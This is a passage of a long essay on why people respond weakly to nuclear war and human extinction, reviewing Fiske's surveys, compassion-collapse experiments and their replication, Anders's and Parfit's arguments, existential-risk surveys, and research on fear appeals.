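The psychologist Susan Fiske doubted that the public's calm during the Cold War needed a special explanation. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), she argued that people reacted to nuclear war much as they did to other political issues. She had set out the evidence in detail in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), which draws on more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults since 1945.

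In one local American survey, the average person put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and in another at one in two. By 1983 about 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. They reported fear and sadness when researchers asked, and 77 per cent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. But they seldom worried about nuclear war, and most did nothing about it, not even signing a petition.

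The surveys partly support Anders's description of what people imagine. Respondents spoke about destroyed buildings and barren land more than about human suffering, and used general phrases such as "utter destruction" about twice as often as concrete details. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human misery. Fiske wondered whether telephone interviews might have encouraged the respondents' abstract answers.

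Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer, who had about a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend felt afraid when someone asked, but she rarely thought about her illness and went on with her life. Some people admired her courage, and others thought she was in denial. No one could tell from her behaviour which view was right.

In Fiske's reading, people were inactive mainly because they felt powerless and had other things on their minds. Activists against nuclear weapons believed that citizens could help to prevent a war, and they thought about the subject more often than inactive people, though only for several minutes a day. Their attitudes to nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought they could do something useful. They considered nuclear war likely and impossible to prevent,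 but they expected to survive it and did not report much worry.

These comparisons do not prove that feeling powerful makes people act, since taking part in a campaign may also make people feel more powerful. They also do not rule out Lifton's account, because people who feel powerless have an especially good reason to avoid thinking about a danger, and Lifton described closing off as a protection against helplessness. The two accounts differ over whether calm citizens are suppressing a strong fear or just aren't very worried. Some clinicians found deep fear in their patients, but those patients were not typical of the public. Fiske concluded that researchers still needed to interview a representative sample in depth.

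Researchers studied reactions to *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, shown in November 1983. People thought about nuclear war more often after the broadcast, and some worried more. Viewers also became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival. But these thoughts faded within weeks, and views on nuclear policy did not measurably change. In one survey, people became far less likely to report that they put the threat out of their minds. This fits Lifton's account, since it suggests that some had been doing so deliberately. But people who had not watched the film also thought about nuclear war more, apparently because of heavy media coverage. Since they had not seen the film's horrors, increased attention explains their reaction better than a breakdown of their defences.

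Fiske warned psychologists who worried about nuclear war not to assume that everyone else felt the same urgency and had suppressed it. She also argued that doing nothing is not irrational if people correctly believe that their activism would have no effect. A larger catastrophe does not necessarily give an individual more power to prevent it. This argument explains inaction better than it explains a lack of worry, because people often worry about things they cannot control.

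### Avoiding compassion that might cost something

Cameron and Payne (2011) tested the idea of defence experimentally in *Escaping Affect*. They suggested that people feel less for groups than for individuals because they expect a group's needs to be emotionally overwhelming, as in Lifton's account, or simply expensive to meet, and therefore hold back their feelings. In a preliminary study, students expected help for eight children to cost more than help for one.

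In the first experiment, 120 students read about the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, and saw either one child or eight, with names, ages and photographs. Half learned in advance that they would have to state how much money they would donate. The others expected only to rate their feelings. If people cannot feel more for eight children than for one, expecting a request for money should not change how feelings for one child compare with feelings for eight.

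Students who did not expect to be asked for money reported more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect it reported slightly more for one child, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The clearest change was that students reported less compassion for the eight children when they expected a request. Expecting a request did not noticeably change how distant students felt from the children, how much they thought help would achieve, or who they thought was responsible for helping.

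The second experiment tested whether a fall in compassion depends on skill at managing emotions. Sixty students saw one, four or eight children, and all expected to be asked for money. For one minute they moved a slider to show how upset they felt, then answered a questionnaire about how well they coped with being upset. Among students who were good at managing their emotions, those who saw more children became less upset, but the number of children made no significant difference among students who were bad at it.

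The skilled students' distress about several children, as shown by the slider, never rose very far. If they had first felt the full distress and then pushed it down, the slider should have risen and then fallen. Cameron and Payne concluded that people prevent such feelings before they start. Such a defence could work for a citizen who has never seen a nuclear attack.

In the third experiment, Cameron and Payne told some of their 112 students to stay detached and feel nothing, and others to let themselves feel whatever came. Students told to stay detached became more upset over time about one child but not about eight. Students told to let themselves feel became more upset whether they saw one child or eight, with no significant difference between the two. But among students who saw eight children, those told to stay detached were not significantly less upset than those told to let themselves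 feel, so the instruction may have had less effect than the overall pattern suggests.

If these results are right, the failure to feel for large groups is less fixed than Anders thought. Cameron told the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2015) that if numbness is a choice "rather than a constraint", people can learn to choose differently. But the experiments were small. The second had only about twenty students for each number of children, and the main interaction in each of the three experiments had a p-value of 0.03, not far below the usual 0.05 threshold. When an effect is real and the samples are large enough, some of the p-values are usually much lower.

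### The 2022 test

*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated the first experiment online with the same text, photographs and compassion scale, but with 1,177 Americans, nearly ten times the original number. Two of the co-authors, Slovic and Västfjäll, had a stake in the outcome because they had long argued that the capacity to feel for large numbers of people is limited.

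Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected to be asked for money. Expecting a request had almost no effect on this difference (partial eta squared was 0.000, compared with 0.04 in the original experiment). Participants' moods also worsened more after seeing eight children. When Hagman and colleagues asked participants how much of an imagined $25 they would give, the amounts did not differ significantly between one child and eight.

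The test had an important weakness, which was that its instructions changed participants' expectations only slightly. Among participants who had read that they would state a donation, 67 per cent said they had expected a request for money. Among those who had read nothing about donations, 59 per cent had expected one anyway, presumably because pictures of suffering children look like a charity appeal. Such a small difference in expectations is unlikely to produce a large difference in compassion.

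Hagman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by ignoring which instructions participants had received and comparing those who had expected a request with those who had not. Those who had expected one felt slightly more compassion, the opposite of what Cameron and Payne's account predicts. But sympathetic people may be more likely to expect a request, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

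They did not repeat the other two experiments, but they gave some participants a short version of the questionnaire about managing emotions. People who managed their emotions well felt more compassion, but this skill had no detectable effect on the difference between responses to one child and to eight. This counts somewhat against the second experiment, although that experiment measured distress from moment to moment, and every student in it expected a request.

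Hagman and colleagues concluded that the original experiment could not refute the idea of a limited capacity. But their own results do not support a very strict limit, because eight children aroused more compassion than one. The results would fit compassion that levels off as the number of children grows, or a defence that people use only when the need is much greater than eight children. Their experiment could not rule out either explanation, mainly because it did not produce the fall in compassion that both were supposed to explain.

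### Capacity, defence and organisation

Limited capacity and defence are both explanations of what happens inside a person, whereas Anders's account of divided labour places the cause largely in institutions that give each person a small task and no responsibility for the result.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity (Anders's supraliminal, Slovic) | People respond too weakly to large numbers even when feeling more would cost them nothing | Presenting the harm on a smaller scale, or relying on rules and calculation instead of feeling |
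| Defence (Lifton, Cameron and Payne) | People respond weakly when feeling would be painful or expensive, and more strongly when it is safe | Making the feeling bearable, with support from others and something useful to do |
| Social organisation (Anders's divided labour) | People respond weakly even to small harms if their own part is minor and the result is out of sight | Showing people the whole result, and giving them responsibility for it and a say in it |

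Fiske's explanation is closest to the last of these, because a real say in nuclear policy would make people less powerless. But Anders thought that exclusion from decisions stopped people from grasping the danger, whereas in Fiske's account they understand it fairly well and focus on other things.

Cameron and Payne point out that the practical advice can conflict. If people's feelings are naturally insensitive to numbers, it makes sense to encourage careful deliberation. If people use deliberation to suppress their feelings, more of it could make them even more numb, and they should trust their first reaction instead. The evidence does not settle which advice is better, because the donation experiments that tested analytical thinking depend on an effect that later failed to replicate.

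Someone who thinks a war planner is unmoved because his capacity to feel is limited might describe a few of the expected victims to him in detail. But if he is defending himself against what he knows, those descriptions might only strengthen the defence, and he may need colleagues with whom he can admit his doubts. If his office deals only with fuel supplies and he never learns what the aircraft are for, someone would have to tell him before either remedy could do much.

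More than one of these explanations can be true, and different ones may apply to different people. The evidence for numbness as a defence is strongest among survivors of Hiroshima, whose suppressed feelings kept returning. Among the Cold War public, powerlessness and lack of attention explain much of the inaction without assuming hidden terror, although some people probably did avoid the subject of nuclear war because it frightened them.

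Lifton treated numbing as both a defence and a limit on what people can feel. He usually defined psychic numbing as a diminished "capacity or inclination" to feel, which covers both inability and unwillingness. In his 1987 essay, he wrote that we resist the image of a world with no people in it and also have no experience from which to form one. He pointed out that we can imagine the world going on after our own death, and that we write wills and buy life insurance for the people who will still be there. Someone could therefore give up every defence against the thought of human extinction and still find it very hard to picture.

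## Whether extinction is a larger number or a different kind of loss

The experiments on refugees, birds and bombs all involved deaths that humanity would survive, so they may be a poor guide to how people think about human extinction.

### An absence with no world around it

In the "Theses", Anders wrote that imagining that someone we love no longer exists is hard enough, but is child's play compared with imagining the end of humanity. When one person dies, the rest of the world remains, including people who miss them, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to miss anyone. Anders thought that our natural imagination could not grasp so complete an absence, but he insisted that we try anyway because we are able to cause it.

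This claim is separate from Anders's claim about large numbers. Suppose humanity consisted of 500 people on one island. Most of us can picture 500 people as a village, but if they all died, nobody would be left to mourn them. If half of today's 8 billion people died, the toll would be eight million times larger, but 4 billion people would be left to mourn them. Anders treated the two claims as one because the bomb threatened both huge numbers of deaths and the end of everything. But his example of a supraliminal deed in the "Theses" was the killing of 100,000 people, which would destroy a city but not end humanity.

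A world without people may not be so hard to imagine. Anyone who has seen a dinosaur in a museum can picture the Earth 100 million years ago, before there were any humans. The hard part may be feeling the emptiness as a loss, since nobody will be there to feel it. Yet people often mind about things in advance. A dying parent can be sad about a wedding that will take place after her death, and someone today can be sad that there might be no music in the year 3000.

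Anders expressed the change by rewriting "All men are mortal", a stock example from logic textbooks. As Pollmann explains, he thought that the Nazi extermination camps had turned it into "All men are exterminable". The bomb then made humankind as a whole exterminable, which he considered even worse. He regarded the camps as an event within history, but thought a nuclear war could end history.

### The dead and the unborn

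Anders could distinguish the end of humankind from the death of everyone alive because he counted past and future people as part of humankind. In the "Commandments", he wrote that mankind is spread over "the provinces of time" as well as over the globe, so whoever kills today's people also kills those who came before and those who would have come after. He argued that once nobody can remember the past, nothing distinguishes what existed from what never did. In the "Theses" he called this the second death of our ancestors. Human history would have been an episode between two nothingnesses, which would merge into one because nobody could tell them apart.

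Taken literally, this is wrong. A woman who farmed a field in the year 900 lived, whether or not anyone remembers her. Nobody does, so by Anders's test she died her second death centuries ago, like nearly everyone else who has ever lived. But Anders wrote only that it would be *as if* our ancestors had never existed, and a weaker version of his point is reasonable. People in the past started things they expected others to continue, including families, languages and sciences, and extinction would end all of them at once.

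Günther Anders thought our actions could already affect future generations. Fallout from a bomb test harms people who are not yet born, so he called our grandchildren neighbours in time and counted them, along with our ancestors, as members of an "International of Generations". He thought both sides in the Cold War were shaping the future, since the communist countries were planning theirs and the West was affecting even the remotest future without a plan. Because people knew this, he considered it criminal negligence to carry on as if they did not.

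Anders compared nuclear war to setting fire to our own house and letting the flames spread to houses that future generations have not yet built. The comparison obscures the difference between harming future people and preventing them from existing. If fallout from a test in 1957 makes a child born in 1970 ill, the test has harmed that child, but if a war in 1957 kills everyone, the child never exists to be harmed. Anders did not explain why it is a loss when someone never lives.

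### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked which step is worse, the one from peace to 99 per cent dead or the one from 99 per cent to 100. He expected most people to choose the step from peace to 99 per cent, but he thought the step from 99 to 100 was much worse.

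Parfit's answer looks reasonable only if we count the lost future as well as the deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the war that kills 99 per cent kills 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors as well adds only 80 million. But those survivors could have rebuilt. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so the last 80 million deaths could prevent nearly all of human history. Parfit thought this mattered whether one cares about total human happiness or about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements of all three would probably come in later centuries.

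*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, going from 99 per cent of people killed to 100 per cent is more than a million times as bad as going from peace to 99 per cent. This assumes that the survivors would recover and that their descendants would avoid every later catastrophe for a very long time.

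Parfit's argument about happiness still treats extinction as a matter of quantity, although most of the people in the total do not exist yet. Someone could do the arithmetic without trying to imagine a world with nobody in it. His argument about science and art is closer to Anders, because it concerns what people hand on from one generation to the next. Later research on human extinction has mostly followed Parfit rather than Anders. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, points out that history and political theory play little part in the field that grew up around Bostrom's work in the early 2000s, and turns to Anders, among others, to fill the gap.

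### Testing Parfit's prediction

Schubert and colleagues were the first to test Parfit's prediction about how most people would answer his question. They put it to about 2,500 people, drawn from the British and American public and students at Oxford. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead or the one from 80 to 100 per cent. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

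Different groups read different versions of the question. One group read about zebras instead of people. Another read about a catastrophe that left people sterile but killed nobody. A third read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, with an explanation that humanity could recover from the deaths of 80 per cent of people but not from extinction. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

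| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages are the shares of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Parfit was right about most people, even though the change from 99 to 80 per cent probably made his prediction less likely to hold. The change raised the number of deaths in the last step and made recovery more plausible, and both should have led more people to choose that step.

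Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on immediate suffering and neglect what comes later. Participants presumably felt less for individual zebras than for individual humans, so more of them thought about the species. More participants also found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, which causes less immediate harm, though in the American sample the increase could have been due to chance.

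Anders's argument could also explain the zebra result, since people would remain to miss the zebras, and their extinction would be an ordinary absence in a world that continues. But sterility would end humanity as completely as killing would, so by his argument it should be just as hard to imagine. The large rise in the British sample therefore supports the explanation by Schubert and colleagues. The American result is too uncertain to add much support for either explanation.

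The reminder about long-term consequences directed participants' attention to the future, but it also included the information that humanity could recover from the deaths of 80 per cent. Some people who answered the basic question may have assumed that it could not. If the survivors are doomed anyway, the difference between 80 per cent dying and extinction is small, even for someone who cares a great deal about the future. The version with the very good future changed several things at once. Participants read that humanity would recover and have a long, happy future, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Their answers show that most people will agree with Parfit under some description, but not which part of the description persuades them.

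In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert takes the results to mean that people's views on extinction are rather unstable, partly because most have never thought much about it. People who have thought about it a great deal answer differently. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the basic question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Careful thought may have led them to this view, or they may have joined the cause because they already held it.

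### Putting existing people first

Most participants gave the answer that Parfit rejected, but this does not show that they failed to grasp what extinction would involve. Someone can understand that extinction would prevent trillions of lives and still deny that this makes it worse. In an unfinished essay that he submitted to a journal in January 2017, Parfit himself set out the principle that one outcome cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off for it, so on this principle extinction is bad only for the people it kills, and the first 80 per cent of deaths are worse than the last 20 per cent, as most participants said.

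The principle also has awkward consequences. Given a choice between painless extinction now and a million years in which everyone's life is too miserable to be worth living, most people would presumably choose extinction. But if people who never exist are not worse off for missing a happy life, it is hard to see how they can be better off for missing a miserable one. A defender can say that misery counts against creating people while happiness does not count in favour of it, but must then explain why.

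Even the modest idea that adding happy people is neutral, neither good nor bad, needs qualification. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or the same child with a very good life. If having the child is neutral in both cases, each outcome is exactly as good as having no child, so the two are equally good. Yet the very good life is plainly better for the child. The philosopher John Broome raised a problem of this kind. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) avoids it by treating the addition of people as neutral only if no other outcome would be better for those same people. With this restriction, the idea that nothing is lost when happy people never exist can survive the objection.

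A milder way to put existing people first is to count future people for less, but this makes little difference if the future is long. If there are 10^16 future lives, as Bostrom estimates, each could count for a millionth of a present life and together they would still outweigh everyone alive today. To resist Parfit's conclusion, a person would have to give future people almost no weight or doubt that most of them will ever exist. Such doubt is reasonable, since nobody can know that humanity will avoid every other disaster for a million years.

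The experiments suggest that few participants held the strict view that only existing people count, because a promise of future happiness should make no difference to someone who holds it. Schubert and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so we can infer that about half of the British participants would have changed their answer if told about a very good future. Between a quarter and a third of the public still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths worse, and some of them may hold the strict view. In a separate survey, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is close to neutral.

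### Yudkowsky's "separate magisterium"

In a chapter on cognitive biases, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an American writer on the dangers of AI, noted that the worst disasters in recorded history, such as the influenza of 1918 and the Second World War, killed tens of millions of people. He argued that much larger disasters, and especially extinction, seem to "trigger a different mode of thinking", which he suspected was stranger than neglect of the future. People who would never hurt a child say that maybe the human species does not deserve to survive. They also stop expecting predictions to require expertise, and treat a happy or sad ending as a matter of taste, as they would in a novel.

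Yudkowsky explained this by the general finding that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Human extinction would include the death of one's own family and the destruction of Paris, yet people who would be horrified by either can discuss extinction calmly. The phrase "human extinction" reminds them of films, prophecies and philosophy books rather than a disease or a war. Anders had likewise complained that the apocalypse remained only a word. But by replacing the word with a list of friends, cities and countries, Yudkowsky treated extinction as a very large number of ordinary losses. A reader who grieved for everyone on the list would still not have considered the people who would never be born, or a world with nobody in it.

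His evidence came from his own conversations. He acknowledged that it was anecdotal and that there was no experimental literature yet on the psychology of existential risk. The same chapter described well-tested effects that could explain inaction more simply. In one experiment, 75 per cent of people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming under the door, but only 10 per cent did so when two other people in the room deliberately ignored it. People may fail to react to the risk of extinction because nobody around them is reacting, whatever they think of the stakes. He also warned readers not to enjoy accusing others of biases, since any unwelcome idea can be made to look like a psychological error.

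Later surveys give his observation limited support. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. It is hard to believe that a third of people would not call the destruction of Paris bad, but the participants were not asked about it. Without that comparison, the surveys cannot show that extinction in particular made them indifferent.

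The main result of Schubert and colleagues suggests that most participants cared so much about the deaths that they overlooked everything else, unlike the people Yudkowsky described, for whom human deaths are "suddenly no longer bad". His description may fit a minority. In the basic version of the question, 12 per cent of the Americans, 17 per cent of the British and 34 per cent of the Oxford students did not rank extinction as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. Some of them may have thought that humanity deserved to die out, but others may have pitied the survivors of a ruined world or misread the question.

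### What a better grasp of numbers would change

Insensitivity to the number of deaths cannot explain why most people reject Parfit's view. Someone who counted every death equally would reject it too, because they would find the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead four times as bad as the step from 80 to 100 per cent. On the square-root curve, the first step feels about eight and a half times as bad, so insensitivity would only exaggerate the common answer.

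People might instead be insensitive to the number of future lives. If they care about the future only a little more when it lasts a million years than when it lasts a thousand, the long future that worried Parfit will hardly affect their judgement. Schubert and colleagues did not test this. They varied how good the future would be and whether participants thought about it, but not its length alone. An experiment could test it by telling one group that humanity will survive for a thousand more years and the other that it will survive for a million, with the same quality of life in both cases.

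Coleman and colleagues tested whether a better sense of scale makes people give preventing extinction a higher priority. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should become society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, which gave them something to compare with the whole world. The comparison lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, so people had been partly insensitive to the size of the loss. But the comparison made no significant difference when participants chose between reducing the risk of extinction and improving healthcare, education and other services.

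Training people to multiply a disaster's probability by its size also failed to change their priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5. How Coleman and colleagues asked about priorities seems to have mattered more than either lesson. In one survey, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, Americans ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. They disagreed far more about its rank than about that of any other issue.

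Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may care more about relieving suffering today than about safeguarding the future, though they did not test this rigorously. People who rank healthcare first for that reason could understand the size of humanity's future as well as Parfit did. If so, changing their minds would take a moral argument rather than a clearer picture of the numbers.

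## Stretching the imagination and learning to fear

Anders doubted that argument alone would make people take nuclear war seriously, since most already agreed it would be terrible and then went back to their own affairs. In his 1956 chapter, he called training the moral imagination the decisive moral task of the time. He recommended "moral stretching exercises" to push imagination and feeling beyond their usual range until they matched what people could now build and destroy.

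### Moral stretching exercises

The "Commandments" describe something like a daily routine. Anders told his readers to begin each morning with the thought "Atom", so that they would not start the day believing in a stable world. He then wanted them to remind themselves that the possible catastrophe would be the work of humans and that it was their own business. He also asked them to say how limited their imagination and feelings are, let this terrify them, and try to break through the limit.

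Anders was much vaguer about how to break through. In 1956 he wrote that he could give no concrete instructions because nobody can put the experience into words. He could describe only the moment before it, when a person recites to himself what he has never managed to imagine or feel, hoping to rouse his imagination and feelings. Anders admitted that this sounded religious and accepted a comparison with mystics' techniques. But he said that mystics try to reach something beyond the human world, whereas the bomb is something people built.

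Because of this vagueness, someone who tries to feel more about 100,000 deaths has no obvious way to tell whether the exercise is working.

Anders did offer evidence that feelings can stretch. He argued that when people brace themselves for a blow, they are already making room for an event too large for their ordinary feelings. He also thought that feelings change over time, though more slowly than tools or ideas, and that every new religion had created feelings of its own. His main example was a symphony by the Austrian composer Anton Bruckner, which lets listeners feel, while it lasts, on a scale they could not reach unaided. Because a human being wrote it, Anders described it as a device people made to enlarge their own capacity to feel.

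The Bruckner example shows that art can produce feelings people would not otherwise have. It does not show that these feelings grow with the number of people in danger, or that they outlast the concert. A listener overwhelmed by the music might still be indifferent to a famine the next day. Anders's other modern example was Nazi propaganda, which he described as producing feelings on a colossal scale to make people accept a system of terror more easily. It supports his claim that feelings can change, but it also gives reason to be wary of changing them on purpose.

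### The courage to be afraid

Anders most wanted to enlarge people's fear. In the "Theses", he explained that "imagining" the end of the world meant being afraid of it, not forming a mental picture of it. His command to expand the imagination was therefore in practice a command to become more capable of fear. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised "freedom from fear", and Anders replied that he was fighting for the freedom to fear.

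He also wanted people to frighten each other. He rewrote the biblical commandment to love one's neighbour as "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself," in the English version quoted in The Brooklyn Rail.

Anders wanted people to feel a particular kind of fear. It should not include the fear of being mocked as cowards, and it should send people into the streets rather than into hiding. It should also be a loving fear, felt for everyone in the world and for future generations as well as for themselves. By this standard, someone who builds a private shelter and stocks it with food has the wrong kind of fear, because he is afraid only for himself.

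These conditions describe a useful fear, but Anders did not explain how to produce it. A person who frightens his neighbour cannot control whether the neighbour joins a protest, builds a shelter or starts avoiding him.

### Commanding the impossible

The remedy of stretching the imagination is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis that large catastrophes are beyond feeling. If people can mourn one death and no more, they cannot follow an instruction to mourn 100,000. If practice can raise that limit, a large catastrophe is not really beyond feeling, and "supraliminal" describes people who haven't practiced.

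One of Anders's replies, written in 1956, was that the capacity to feel is elastic, but only up to a point. This removes the contradiction but gives the remedy little support. Someone who learned to mourn a hundred people instead of one would have achieved something extraordinary, but would still not be mourning the other 99,900 dead in Anders's example.

Anders also argued that nobody can know where the limit lies before trying to pass it. He wrote that the situation is hopeless if feeling is rigid, but that a moralist may not assume this in advance, because the assumption could come from laziness or an untested theory. That is a good reason to try once, but a weaker one after each failure, and Anders himself described a bad failure. After the war, a bomber pilot who had helped devastate cities tried to grasp fully what he had done. He could not, and fled in distress to a monastery. A year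 later the newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it."

The best reply is in Thesis 14, where Anders conceded that the effort might make no progress but wrote that every failure is healthy, because it puts us on guard against starting anything else whose effects exceed our capacity to fear. In this version, the exercise works as a test. A weapons designer tries to fear a new bomb as much as its effects warrant, finds that he cannot, and concludes that he should not build it. He can reach this conclusion even if his capacity to fear never grows, much as an engineer who cannot calculate the load on a bridge should refuse to open it.

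This keeps the command from being absurd, but it has drawbacks. Few people could feel the full horror of a dam bursting above a large city, or of a national grid failure in winter, so a strict version of the test would forbid many things besides bombs. The conclusion is also a rule, and someone who has accepted it no longer needs to repeat the exercise. Anders's best defence therefore brings him close to those who would rather rely on rules than on feelings.

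### Exaggeration as a method

Anders meant his own writing to stretch the reader's imagination. In the introduction to his 1956 book, he warned that parts of it would seem exaggerated because they were. He argued that some things are invisible to the naked eye and can be known only when enlarged, as under a microscope. He portrayed changes in people's minds as complete when they had only begun, and he admitted that he risked passing off caricatures as portraits. His remark that he could find no fear of the bomb anywhere may be best read as a deliberate exaggeration of this kind.

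Anders also thought that because everybody played the bomb down, a writer should exaggerate it by the same amount, so that the two errors would cancel. Van Munster and Sylvest compare the method to shock therapy. In *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, Costello (2014) reads Anders's philosophy as a series of imaginative interventions meant to make resistance possible.

### What frightening messages achieve

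Anders assumed that the right sort of fear would lead to action. Psychologists were already testing a similar idea with fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to change what people do. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment in which American high-school students heard lectures on dental hygiene. The most frightening lecture improved the students' habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified, all of which Anders would have recognised from his own audiences: people stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or avoid and play down the message.

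Later evidence is more favourable to fear appeals. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that about 61 per cent of people who received the message would score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if it had no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. The messages worked better when they told people about something effective they could do, and when the recommended action was needed only once.

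It is easier to change people's intentions than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not make people more likely to get vaccinated. According to *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1990 to 2011, threatening road safety messages frightened people but had no detectable effect on their driving.

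The extended parallel process model, an influential theory, explains why fear sometimes fails to make people act. As *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes it, a frightened person can try to control either the danger or the fear. A smoker who believes he can quit may throw away his cigarettes, while one who thinks he can't may get rid of the fear instead by deciding that the warnings are nonsense.

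Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, tested this theory with a stricter meta-analysis. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's efficacy, meaning their belief that an action is available and would reduce the danger. A greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Only six studies qualified, so this result is less secure than that of the larger analysis, in which fear had some effect even without advice on what to do. Both analyses suggest that fear works best when people have a useful way to respond.

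Anders wanted fear to drive people into the street rather than under the bed, which is very close to the distinction between controlling a danger and controlling a fear. He also suggested actions such as protesting and refusing to work on the bomb. But he undermined his readers' sense of efficacy by telling them that the danger would never end. Even if governments destroyed every bomb, he wrote in the "Commandments", people would still know how to make new ones, so humankind would have to prevent the catastrophe again every day. He may well have been right, but as a fear appeal his message combines an enormous threat with a task that nobody can ever finish.

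It is also uncertain whether people should feel fear in proportion to the danger, as Anders demanded. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes that some research has found a straight-line relationship between fear and persuasion, and some a curved one. If persuasion levels off or falls at high levels of fear, a campaigner who tried to make people as afraid as an apocalypse warrants would raise their fear past the point where more of it helps to persuade them.

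### The Day After and the fear of fallout

*The Day After* came close to testing Anders's remedy on a national scale. On 20 November 1983, around 100 million Americans watched missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors die of radiation sickness. The film's closing text said that a real attack would probably be worse, which was also Anders's point about the limits of imagination. But the surveys Fiske reviewed showed that the film had little lasting effect on the public.

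The film was an imperfect test of Anders's idea, because he wanted daily practice and this was a single evening. Fear appeals also work better when they tell people what to do, and the film gave viewers no particular action to take. Still, if two hours of burning cities had so little effect, Anders's instruction to think "Atom" every morning was unlikely to have much more.

Vivid experience may matter more for the few people who control the weapons because, unlike most television viewers, they can act on what they imagine. Ronald Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". That summer, senior American officials had taken part in Proud Prophet, a war game that lasted about two weeks and used the real war plans. Slovic and Lin report that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were personally involved, and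 that the game ended in a global thermonuclear exchange. Afterwards the administration spoke about nuclear war much less aggressively, but it had other reasons to soften its language, so neither event proves that imagining a war changed policy.

An earlier fear had a clearer public effect. In the 1950s, Americans learned that nuclear tests were scattering radioactive fallout over their towns. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) says the resulting fears led to a campaign against testing, which Adlai Stevenson took up when he ran for president in 1956. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests.

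Fallout was a far smaller danger than nuclear war, but it was already happening, it threatened people's own children, and governments could stop most of it by ending open-air tests. People who feared it could picture the danger and had a specific demand to make. As the title of Boyer's article suggests, activism then gave way to apathy, though the treaty stayed in force after the fear had gone. Anders had warned readers in 1957 not to become complacent once the tests stopped, because the bombs would still be there.

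### Practising on one person

Experiments on perspective-taking show that people can feel more for others when asked to imagine their perspective. In *Empathy and Attitudes* (1997), Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues played students an interview with a young woman who had AIDS. Afterwards, students who had been asked to imagine how she felt expressed more positive attitudes towards people with AIDS in general than students asked to listen objectively. Imagining one person's feelings can therefore improve attitudes towards a large group. But the students did not have to imagine thousands of people, and a more positive attitude towards a group does not mean feeling more as the group gets larger.

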